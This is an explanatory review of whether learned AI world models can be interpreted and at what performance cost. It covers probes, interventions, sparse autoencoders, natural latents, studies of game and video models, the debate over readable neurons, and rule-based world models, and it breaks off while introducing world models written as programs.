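# Whether learned world models can be made interpretable, and what it costs in performance

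## What a learned world model is and what it means to understand one

A learned world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how its environment will change when the system acts. A robot with such a model can simulate a movement before making it, and a game-playing program can compare several moves before choosing one. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives and choose the best. Early AI programmers wrote such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, could answer questions about blocks on a table, but hand-written models failed in more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Neural networks revived the idea because they learn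 the model from data. Since nobody writes the rules of a learned model, researchers can't simply look them up.

### The working parts

Two parts do the predicting. The encoder, h, turns observations such as camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z. The transition model, f, takes the latent state and an action a and computes the next latent state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, use a notation that simplifies to this:

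z(t) = h(observations up to time t)

z(t+1) = f(z(t), a(t))

Feeding the predicted state back into f with another action gives a prediction two steps ahead. Repeating this produces a chain of predictions called a rollout. Errors tend to accumulate along a rollout because each step builds on the errors of the one before.

Many systems add a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image, or a reward predictor, which estimates the score the agent will earn on its task, but neither is essential. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for inspecting world models. Every model in it must supply an encoder and a transition model, plus a starting state and a way of sampling, while the decoder and reward predictor are optional. The decoder is more useful to people than to the agent, because it is the only part whose output a person can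 look at. Researchers can also fit a decoder afterwards. *H-JEPA* (2026) describes one trained on a frozen model purely for visualisation. Even with a decoder, the image doesn't show which numbers in the latent state encode which information.

The latent state also differs from the true state of the environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that the latent state is a summary built from observations and need not correspond one to one with the true state.

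### One step of a pendulum

Take a pole on a pivot, with a motor that can push it either way. Its physical state fits in three numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle and its angular velocity, and the only action is a torque. Suppose the pole stands 30 degrees from upright and is falling at one radian per second. The three numbers are 0.87, 0.50 and 1.00. A fiftieth of a second later the angle has grown by about one degree, so the first two have become 0.86 and 0.52. The angular velocity has changed too, at a rate that a textbook gives as

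(g/L) sin θ + u/(mL²)

for a frictionless pole with all its mass m at the end of length L, where g is the strength of gravity, θ the angle from upright and u the torque.

A learned model starts with none of this. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) is a system for controlling simulated robots and other moving bodies. Its camera version receives the three latest frames, because a single frame shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving. The encoder turns the frames into 512 numbers. The transition model takes those numbers and the torque, and predicts the 512 numbers for the next step. The pendulum then moves, the camera takes another frame, and the encoder computes 512 numbers from the updated frames. Training reduces the difference between the predicted numbers and the encoded ones.

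None of the 512 numbers carries the label "angle", and the prediction task does not require that any of them be the angle. To see why, take any reversible recipe M for mixing the numbers together. Let the new encoder apply h and then M, and let the new transition model be

f′(z, a) = M(f(M⁻¹(z), a)),

which unmixes the state, predicts, and mixes again. If the decoder and reward predictor undo the mixing as well, the new model forecasts the pendulum exactly as well as the old one, with numbers that look entirely different. Accurate prediction therefore leaves the choice of coordinates open, and training has no particular reason to settle on the textbook's.

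If the encoder gives the same list for every image, the transition model can predict perfectly in latent space without having learned anything. Researchers call this collapse. Preventing it requires another training signal, and the choice of signal affects what the latent state retains.

### Explicit and implicit models

The systems most often discussed in this debate differ mainly in that signal. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, an agent that reconstructs its input images, predicts reward, and learns how to act inside its own rollouts. It uses a single configuration for more than 150 tasks. TD-MPC2 has no decoder, and its latent state must support predictions of reward, long-run value, and the next latent state. A planner searches the model for good actions (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

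*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines two learned simulators of Atari games, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS turns each frame into 16 symbols from a fixed codebook and predicts the next symbols with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, which gradually removes noise from an image.

Joint-embedding models predict the latent state of a missing or future observation without reconstructing its pixels. V-JEPA 2 (Assran and colleagues, 2025) learns this way from video. LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is a small joint-embedding model trained on camera images and actions, without reward. It prevents collapse with a penalty that spreads the latent states into a bell-shaped distribution. In the versions that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested on the pendulum, LeWorldModel's latent state has 192 numbers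 and DreamerV3's has 1,536.

All of these are explicit world models, since each has a separate predictive component that an analyst can run by itself. (Hansen and colleagues use the term differently, calling TD-MPC2's model "implicit" because it lacks a decoder.) A world model is implicit when a network trained for something else encodes the same sort of knowledge in its internal activity. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to predict moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside it, though they had not trained it on the board. Other researchers have searched game-playing networks such as AlphaZero for comparable knowledge. Language models are a less certain case. As Zhu argues, text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict it may teach a network something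 about how the world changes, but plausible text does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions.

In an explicit model, the analyst knows where f is and has to work out what it computes. An implicit model is harder to analyse because the analyst must first establish that anything like f exists. Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and David Abel have proved that sufficiently general goal-directed agents must encode a world model, while sceptics suspect that language models contain only a loose collection of rules of thumb.

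### Four meanings of "interpretable"

People who call a world model interpretable may be making any of four claims. The first and most modest is that someone can decode a quantity from the latent state, as when a simple formula recovers the pole's angle from the 512 numbers. The second is that the model uses that quantity, so that changing the angle in the latent state changes the predicted motion to match. The third is more demanding. It is that someone can state the rule by which the state changes, which for the pendulum means writing down the textbook equation or an equivalent and showing that the transition model computes it. The fourth concerns only behaviour, and is that the model correctly answers what-if questions, such as where the pole would be if the motor pushed at full strength for half a second.

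What-if questions can be interventional or counterfactual. An interventional question is about what would happen if an agent took a given action from a given state. A counterfactual question is about how a particular past case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether a pole that fell over on the last attempt would still have fallen if the motor had pushed harder.

Showing that one of the four claims holds does not establish the others. An encoder could store the angle perfectly while the transition model corrupts it at the next step. People could use a simulator to answer every question about the pendulum without being able to interpret its internals. A model has faithful dynamics when predicting in latent space gives the same result as letting the environment change and then encoding it. A model can lack this property even when every quantity of interest is decodable.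 Much apparent disagreement about whether world models are interpretable comes from people testing different claims.

### Probes and internal interventions

Researchers usually test decodability with a probe, a small predictor trained to read a known quantity from a model's internal activity. For the pendulum, they would record thousands of latent states together with the true angles, fit a formula of the form "angle = Wz + b" to most of them, and check it on the rest. (In practice they would fit the sine and cosine, since an angle jumps when the pole completes a turn.) If such a simple formula works, the information is present and easy to extract. Success with a large nonlinear probe is weaker evidence, because the probe may be computing the angle itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend simple probes and a control in which the probe is trained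 to predict random labels from the same activity. If it does almost as well on the random labels, its success on the true ones is very little evidence that the model encodes the quantity.

Even a highly accurate probe does not prove that a network uses the information the probe reads. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed this with a vision network trained to count shapes. The network holds a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the image, plus one summary token. They ran it on an image with two shapes and on the same image with one shape removed, then copied the remaining shape's token from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, although probes could barely read the count from such tokens. In the final layers, probes read the count with more than 90 percent accuracy, but copying the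 token had no effect on the answer. The experiment covered only one network and synthetic images, but a single counterexample is enough to show that decodability does not imply use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for a language model that judged factual statements: many of the features a probe relied on did not drive the model's behaviour.

The transplant is an example of an internal intervention, a deliberate change to a model's activity made to see whether the output changes as expected. Researchers can also push the activity along the direction w that a probe has found, replacing z with z + αw for some chosen strength α, as Zhang did with IRIS. Or they can erase whatever lies along that direction:

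z̃ = z − (z·w / ‖w‖²) w

If erasing the information damages the predictions, the model was probably using it, provided the erasure removed nothing else. If the predictions survive, the model may still have been using the information, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note. When an intervention does change a prediction, the change should also be the expected one, since a hard enough push in almost any direction will disturb a prediction. Better evidence would be that a shift along the "angle" direction equivalent to ten degrees makes the model predict a pole tilted ten degrees further.

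### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the analyst thought to look for. An analyst could try to discover what else a latent state holds by interpreting each number in it, but superposition may make this impossible. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to some concept. For example, three features can be stored in two dimensions as arrows 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, a reading along its arrow correctly gives 1, but a reading along the second arrow gives −0.5 although the second feature is absent. With hundreds of dimensions, a network can keep this interference small by fitting in many arrows at nearly right angles, but any single number then takes part in many unrelated features. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis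 about large language models, and that units responding to several unrelated concepts can arise without it.

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to undo the overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a crowded list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. It might expand the pendulum's 512 numbers, z, into 4,096 numbers, s, and then rebuild z from them by means of a table of directions D. Training minimises

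‖z − Ds‖² + λ‖s‖₁

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second, weighted by λ, discourages the use of many entries at once. Ideally each entry then stands for one recognisable thing. Someone still has to work out what that thing is, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it. The method has known faults: some entries duplicate each other, one concept may split across several, and two training runs can produce different sets. An entry with a convincing name has also passed only the decoding test until an intervention shows that the model uses it.

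### Two kinds of cost

Making a model readable can lower its task performance, which researchers usually measure by task reward, the score the agent earns. It can also increase the memory or computation the model needs. Either effect can occur without the other. The inspection library that Challagundla and colleagues built makes each step take about 12 percent longer, even when nobody is using it, but doesn't change the model's predictions. Restricting the latent state to three named numbers might instead produce a model that needs less computation but plays worse. LeWorldModel wasn't designed for readability, but it shows that a large reduction in computation need not bring a large drop in task performance. It has 15 million parameters, was trained on one graphics processor in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained vision networks. Maes and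 colleagues found its task results competitive with those of the slower models. Anyone who claims that readability reduces performance should therefore specify whether they mean task reward, memory use or computation.

Researchers hold four broad views on whether these losses in performance are avoidable and which kind of understanding justifies them. Those who probe trained networks, including Zhang, hold that learned world models can be read to a useful degree as they are. Advocates of interpretability by design, including people who write world models as programs, disagree and argue that a model must be built from readable parts. Theoretical work on superposition and compression supports a third view, that readability and efficiency conflict, because a compact code need not keep human concepts separate. The fourth view, which draws mainly on the work of Richens, Everitt and Abel, is that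 a model can be understood by asking it what-if questions, whatever its internal structure.

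## The view that learned world models can be read as they are

People who hold this view expect a network that becomes good at predicting the world to become readable too, without anyone designing it to be. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, makes the most ambitious case in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023). Ruthenis divides an advanced AI system into a world model, a planner and many learned heuristics, and predicts that the world model will be the easiest part to understand. It would be a separate module that stores information in a consistent format, and its units would be concepts that people recognise. Researchers who worked out the format could then read the whole model at once instead of one feature at a time.

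### One module in a consistent format

Agents such as DreamerV3 have a separate world model because their designers built one. Ruthenis expects a separate world model to arise even where nobody imposes it, and gives the example of an AI system that plays chess and also argues with people. The system can learn two unrelated models if the two activities never affect each other. But if an opponent can argue with it during a match, a heated argument may distract the opponent from the board, and losing may change the opponent's mood. A system that keeps its knowledge of chess separate from its knowledge of arguing will miss these connections, and more of them matter the further ahead it plans. Its planner also can't determine in advance which facts a goal will depend on, so it needs access to all of them.

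The argument for a consistent format is that specialised parts of a system work together by sending compressed messages, which the receiver can use only if their structure stays stable. The planner and all the heuristics would draw on the same world model, so a concept stored in a one-off format would be useless to most of them. Ruthenis expects no such consistency inside the heuristics, since only their inputs and outputs need it.

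Ruthenis concedes that the evidence from language models pointed against a unified world model. Researchers had edited a model's stored facts so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model gave that location when asked about the tower, but it didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. If it stored everything about Rome together, it should have. Ruthenis offers three explanations: researchers have overlooked a unified world model, systems develop one only at a higher level of capability, or training does not favour one at all. Ruthenis believes in a mixture of the first two. The second explanation makes the prediction hard to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any system that lacks a unified model as not yet capable enough.

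Ruthenis also distinguishes a world model's repository of concepts from the simulation engine that uses them to run scenarios, and is less sure that people could follow the simulations, because the heuristics would interfere with them in opaque ways. In the pendulum example, this means more confidence about reading the latent state than about reading the transition model.

### Natural abstractions

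A consistent format would help little if the concepts stored in it were unfamiliar to people. Ruthenis expects them to be familiar because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. According to this hypothesis, efficient abstractions are largely features of the environment rather than of the learner, so different learners in the same environment will arrive at similar concepts. Steven Byrnes disagrees and expects the contents of learned world models to be inscrutable. A reader of Ruthenis's essay pointed out that even if a strong version of the hypothesis were true, only some concepts would be readable, namely those that have a natural abstraction, that the AI system has learned faithfully, and that people can understand.

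Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a precise result in this area. They consider two learners who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)  (mediation)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)  (redundancy)

Mediation means that once Λ is known, neither observation gives further information about the other. Redundancy means that either observation is enough to work out Λ. The pendulum's angle nearly meets both conditions. If we cut a photograph of the pole so that each piece shows half the pole, either piece shows which way the pole leans and so gives the angle. If only the angle and random camera noise vary, someone who knows the angle learns nothing about one piece by looking at the other.

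The theorem assumes that both learners' hidden variables satisfy mediation. The first learner can then guarantee that her variable is a function of the second learner's, whatever variable he chooses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" half holds because any information that X₁ and X₂ share must pass through the second learner's variable, and a natural latent consists entirely of such shared information. The "only if" half holds because the second learner could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable. To be a function of his variable in both cases, hers must be computable from each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

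The result still holds, with a bounded error, when the conditions are only approximately true. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the underlying bound with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first is 0.058 bits. It follows that someone who knew only the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

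The result leaves an important gap for interpretability because "a function of" puts no limit on how complicated the function may be. The reversible mixing of the pendulum's 512 numbers in the previous section loses no information, so a natural latent can still be recovered afterwards, though the function that recovers it may be very complicated. The theorem guarantees that this function exists, but not that a simple probe will find it. Natural latents also don't always exist, and a real network may fail to match another learner's predictions or to satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, but don't prove, that trained networks will use natural latents when they do exist. They argue that a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity should tend to settle on it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks do.

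### Boards and plans inside game-playing networks

The experiments began with Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves. Linear probes for black and white pieces worked poorly, so they needed nonlinear probes to read the board well. When they altered the network's activity to correspond to a board with one square changed, its predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later found that linear probes worked if they were trained to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. The result encouraged people who think networks are readable, because the earlier difficulty had come from the researchers' choice of labels. This does not show that every accurate predictor contains a coherent world model, and a network trained on Manhattan taxi routes became the standard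 counterexample.

Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned by trial and error and had no separate world model. For each square of the board, probes could read the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together these readings formed a route, which the network extended and revised over several internal steps. When Bush and colleagues altered the network's internal activity along the directions the probes had identified, they could make the agent follow a different route. This is good evidence that the agent used what the probes read. However,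 a full world model would also cover the actions the agent rejects, which a plan leaves out.

### Reading two Atari simulators

Unlike the Othello and Sokoban networks, the Atari simulators IRIS and DIAMOND are explicit world models. In the study published in March 2026, Zhang recorded the internal activity of both models on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, and took the true positions and scores from the console's memory. The table gives the R² values of the best linear probes on Breakout. A value of 1 is a perfect reading, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse.

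| Source of the reading | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect figures for the paddle and the score are the least informative, because a probe can read both straight from the pixels. The ball's horizontal position is better evidence. Probes could not recover it from the raw pixels or from an untrained network, so training must have made it more accessible. Nonlinear probes raised the figure to only 0.91 for both models, and in Pong the linear probes reached 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Zhang's description of the game state as approximately linear is fair for these variables, although the ball's height in Breakout was hard to read with either kind of probe.

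It also matters where in the model the information is. In IRIS, a probe on the encoder already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the ten transformer layers that make the predictions raised the score by only 0.02. In DIAMOND, the ball was easiest to read at the network's narrowest point. At one later stage, a linear probe scored −0.27 while a nonlinear one scored 0.91, so the information was still there but not in a form a linear probe could read. These results mostly concern how the models represent a frame. Zhang did not probe for the ball's velocity, which a model needs to predict where the ball will go next.

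In IRIS playing Breakout, Zhang also pushed the activity of a middle layer along a probe's direction. This changed the predicted next symbols, and larger pushes produced larger changes, with a correlation of at least 0.96. The correlation is weaker support than it may appear, because Zhang does not report a comparison with random directions, which might have shown the same pattern. The measurement also did not show whether pushing the ball's position to the left made the model predict a ball further left. The Othello experiment included this kind of check. Pushes along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of pushes along the ball's, which Zhang takes to mean that the model relies more on the paddle.

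### Physics in video models

Video models are larger and handle far more varied scenes. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, studied the encoders of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels. One test used pairs of videos that were identical until one broke the laws of physics, for example when an object vanished. Linear probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 could barely distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, but about a third of the way through the network their accuracy jumped from around 50 percent to between 85 and 95 percent. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output, so an analyst who looked only at the final layer would have underestimated what the model represents.

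Joseph and colleagues made videos of a single moving ball. Probes could decode its speed from the earliest layers, but its direction of motion only from a third of the way through the network onwards. The direction was spread across some 40 to 50 separate dimensions of the network's activity. Changing one of them had almost no effect, leaving an error of more than 80 degrees. Joseph and colleagues could set the direction accurately only by adjusting all of them together, which brought the error below half a degree. They judged success by what a probe then decoded, so the experiment shows that they could control the representation, but not that the model would have predicted a different future.

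This result is mixed for Ruthenis, because the physics is decodable but not in the compact, shared format that the argument leads one to expect. If the network reused one representation of motion for many purposes, the dimensions that encode direction should overlap with those that separate possible from impossible events, but the two sets were almost at right angles. They did depend on some of the same mechanisms. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed attention to nearby patches and frames in layers about a third of the way through the network, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy at telling possible from impossible videos fell from 78 to 62 percent, while recognition of objects in still images barely changed. The format may depend on training. Joseph and colleagues mention a transformer trained on physics simulations in which other researchers could control physical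 phenomena through only a few dimensions.

How readable the physics looks also depends on the probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that linear probes of V-JEPA models scored only 43 to 48 percent on a benchmark of matched video pairs. Small nonlinear networks scored 72 to 88 percent, and probes that could compare moments in time scored above 93 percent. The information was clearly present in the models, but the stronger probes may have computed part of the physics themselves.

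### Tools that work across architectures

Each of these studies needed its own code because the standard interpretability software is built for language models and doesn't support actions or rollouts. Challagundla and colleagues designed the WorldModelLens library to solve this problem. Someone writes an adapter for each architecture that translates the model's internals into the common set of operations described in the previous section and specifies which optional parts the model has. A middle layer gives every piece of internal activity a name and a time step so that an analyst can record or overwrite it. Probes, sparse autoencoders and other analyses use only those names, so they run unchanged on a Dreamer agent or on IRIS.

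Its most useful feature for world models is replay. An analyst records a rollout, runs it again with one piece of activity overwritten at a chosen step, and sees how the rest of the predicted future changes. For the pendulum, that would mean altering the encoded angle at step five and checking whether the predicted swing from step six onwards fits the new angle. The library can also measure how much of a result a single piece of activity accounts for. It runs the model on a clean input and a corrupted one, copies one piece of clean activity into the corrupted run, and calculates

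(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the model's score in that run. A value of 1 means that the copied piece restored the result completely.

Shared tools make findings comparable, but they can't make a model readable. This toolkit is also at an early stage. Challagundla and colleagues have adapters for nine model types but have demonstrated the full set of analyses on only one, I-JEPA, which predicts missing parts of still images and takes no actions. They found that the image patches that received the most attention in I-JEPA were often not the ones that mattered most to its prediction. Recording all the internal activity also made the model nearly seven times slower, so a full analysis must be run offline.

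### Larger models and unknown variables

One objection to the evidence from games is that the games are small and researchers already knew what to look for. Breakout has a handful of important variables, which are stored in the console's memory, but nobody has a list of the important variables in a hospital or a city. The video experiments partly address this objection because they use large general-purpose networks, but Joseph and colleagues still probed for quantities they had chosen in advance, mostly in computer-generated scenes. To find variables that nobody has listed, researchers need to start from the network's own units and work out what each one does.

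In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that reading learned models as they are is much easier than most researchers had assumed. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI startup, and had earlier helped find the examples that persuaded many researchers that single neurons (hidden units that each output one number) mix unrelated concepts. In the best-known example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks he and others misread it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, he thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both.

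Cammarata's main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had made sense. When he trained versions with later improvements to the architecture, on the same data and at the same size, he judged 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret. He then varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. The smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds, but they were no less readable. This is evidence against the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts when they run short of neurons, which predicts that smaller versions would be harder to read. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones. For instance, a neuron in a language model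 first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself".

Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output, and the two sides can play different roles. About 7 percent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the new audits as preliminary, and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

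*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea more strictly. The researchers had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and checked whether the descriptions predicted what the neurons did. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This was a fairly easy test, because the comparison was with random text, most of which would have nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its output with values simulated from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage to the model's predictions. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

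Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, which look unrelated, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text, usually less accurately than trained classifiers, and to help an auditor find behaviours hidden in finetuned models.

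Other researchers are unconvinced or think the claims go too far. The news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Even if single neurons are readable, the number of them is a problem. Tigges and colleagues had found that switching off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations for each word or word fragment made the model's predictions only slightly worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a greater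 number. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, and an analyst would have to read them for every word.

Readable neurons would not guarantee that a world model's latent state is readable too, though they might show how the transition model computes its predictions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons probably don't store overlapping features, but expects features to overlap in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers through which a transformer's layers pass information to one another. A world model's latent state does a similar job, carrying information from the encoder to the transition model and from each step to the next. The recent neuron studies also concern image-recognition networks and language models, which have no separate transition model. A more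 direct test would be to describe the neurons in the transition model of an agent such as DreamerV3 and see whether the descriptions predict how the latent state changes when the agent acts.

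## The view that world models should be built from readable parts

Advocates of interpretability by design prefer to build a model from parts that people already understand, so that researchers don't have to probe the trained network to work out what its internal activity means. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) drew the same contrast for machine learning in general, between transparent models and explanations added later.

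One argument for building world models from readable parts is that people can correct them. Bai and Xiong (2026) point out in *VisualPatchWorld* that neural world models can plan well but leave their dynamics implicit, so nobody can trace a wrong prediction to a wrong law and edit that law. If a pendulum simulator written as an equation has the wrong pole length, an engineer can change one number, but in a neural transition model the same error has no single location.

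Another argument comes from safety engineering. Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller will never bring a system into a dangerous state, but the proof has to be about quantities with a known physical meaning. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, argue that guarantees about an uninterpretable latent state do not carry over to the physical world. For example, a proof that 512 unlabelled numbers stay within certain limits does not establish that a balancing pole stays upright.

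Designers differ over which parts must be readable. Some name every entry of the latent state, some write the transition model as rules or code, and some do both.

### Named concepts and given rules

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, October 2026) does both. Its Concept-Grounded World Models play games on a grid. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image of the grid into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each concept in each cell, so nobody needs a probe to find out what a number is meant to represent. For example, one number gives the degree to which it is true that the agent is in row 1, column 2, and another does the same for a wall in row 1, column 3.

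The transition model has nothing to learn. It is a set of rules that people write in temporal logic, a language for statements about what holds now, next, eventually or always. One of them is

(agent₁,₂ ∧ right ∧ ¬wall₁,₃) → X agent₁,₃

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and X means "at the next step". If the agent is in row 1, column 2, and moves right, and there is no wall in column 3, then it will be in column 3 at the next step. Since the encoder outputs degrees of truth, the rules must also work with fractions. In the version used for training, "not a" is 1 − a, and "a and b" is a × b. Suppose the encoder gives 0.9 to the agent's position and 0.1 to the wall. A move to the right then satisfies the condition to degree 0.9 × 1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, and if nothing else could have brought the agent to column 3, the model predicts it there to the same degree.

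Training adjusts only the encoder, and no label tells it where the agent is in any image. Each recorded game comes with just a few yes-or-no labels, such as whether the agent eventually reached the goal. The training loss has four terms:

L = L_spec + L_cons + L_pred + λL_H

- L_spec compares the labels with the truth values that the model calculates for the same statements.
- L_cons penalises states that break a rule which always holds, such as the rule that the agent and a wall never share a cell.
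- L_pred compares the next state according to the rules with the state that the encoder computes from the next image.
- L_H discourages the encoder from committing to values near 0 or 1 too early, and its weight λ falls to zero over the first half of training.

An encoder can satisfy the rules without recognising the concepts. One rule is that if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, the cell to its right contains a wall. An encoder that detects no agent anywhere never breaks this rule. Andreoni and colleagues therefore let such a rule change the encoder's values for walls but not its values for the agent. They measured recognition with the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every instance of a concept and makes no false detections. In their hardest training game, the score was 1.00 with both this restriction and L_H. It fell to 0.25 without the restriction and to 0.63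 without L_H.

In that game, Two Rooms, the agent must step on a button that opens a door, avoid lava and reach a goal in the other room. The researchers compared their model with LeWorldModel and with NeSy-MM, an earlier system that also combines a neural encoder with written rules but samples definite states instead of using degrees of truth. The table gives F1 scores after training on 3,200 games for the two things that change during a game, the agent's position and the state of the door.

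| Model | Encoded from the image | After a 40-step rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-Grounded World Model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LeWorldModel, adapted to the grid | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| NeSy-MM | 0.51 | 0.42 |

LeWorldModel has no named concepts, so the researchers used the true positions to train a linear probe that reads them from its latent state. It scored perfectly on single images, which means an ordinary latent state was as easy to decode as one with names built in. This supports the people who prefer to interpret models as they are. LeWorldModel fell behind only during rollouts, where it had to learn the rules that the other two systems were given. With 50 training games instead of 3,200, its score after 40 steps was 0.57, while the Concept-Grounded World Model still reached 0.98. LeWorldModel's results also depended on the adaptation, which gave it a separate latent vector for each cell. With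 its original 192 numbers for the whole scene, its score fell to zero within ten steps.

To plan, the Concept-Grounded World Model adjusts a sequence of actions to make the statement "the agent eventually reaches the goal" as true as possible. In the version of Two Rooms with a door but no lava, it solved every test, while LeWorldModel solved 38 percent. The researchers then changed the door so that, once the agent had pressed the button, it opened and closed at alternate steps. After they rewrote the transition rules and left the encoder unchanged, the Concept-Grounded World Model solved 95 percent of the tests. LeWorldModel, without retraining, solved 7 percent. The comparison is uneven because the researchers had no way to give LeWorldModel the new door rule, but being able to make such changes is one of the main attractions of readable rules.

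The drawback is that someone must know the rules completely in advance. Andreoni and colleagues assume that the written rules fully determine every transition, without randomness, and that a single image shows everything relevant. For the pendulum, someone would have to give the model the textbook equation, and even then a single image would not show the angular velocity. The design therefore solves the problem of recognising known concepts in images but leaves out the part of a world model that learns how the world changes. The researchers suggest learning missing rules from data, but warn that weaker knowledge may allow "reasoning shortcuts", where the concepts satisfy the rules but stand for the wrong things.

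### World models written as programs

Language models can generate readable rules, so people don't have to write them by hand. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a code world model uses a language model to write a program, which then predicts the next state. Anyone can read the program, edit it, or run it twice and get the same answer.

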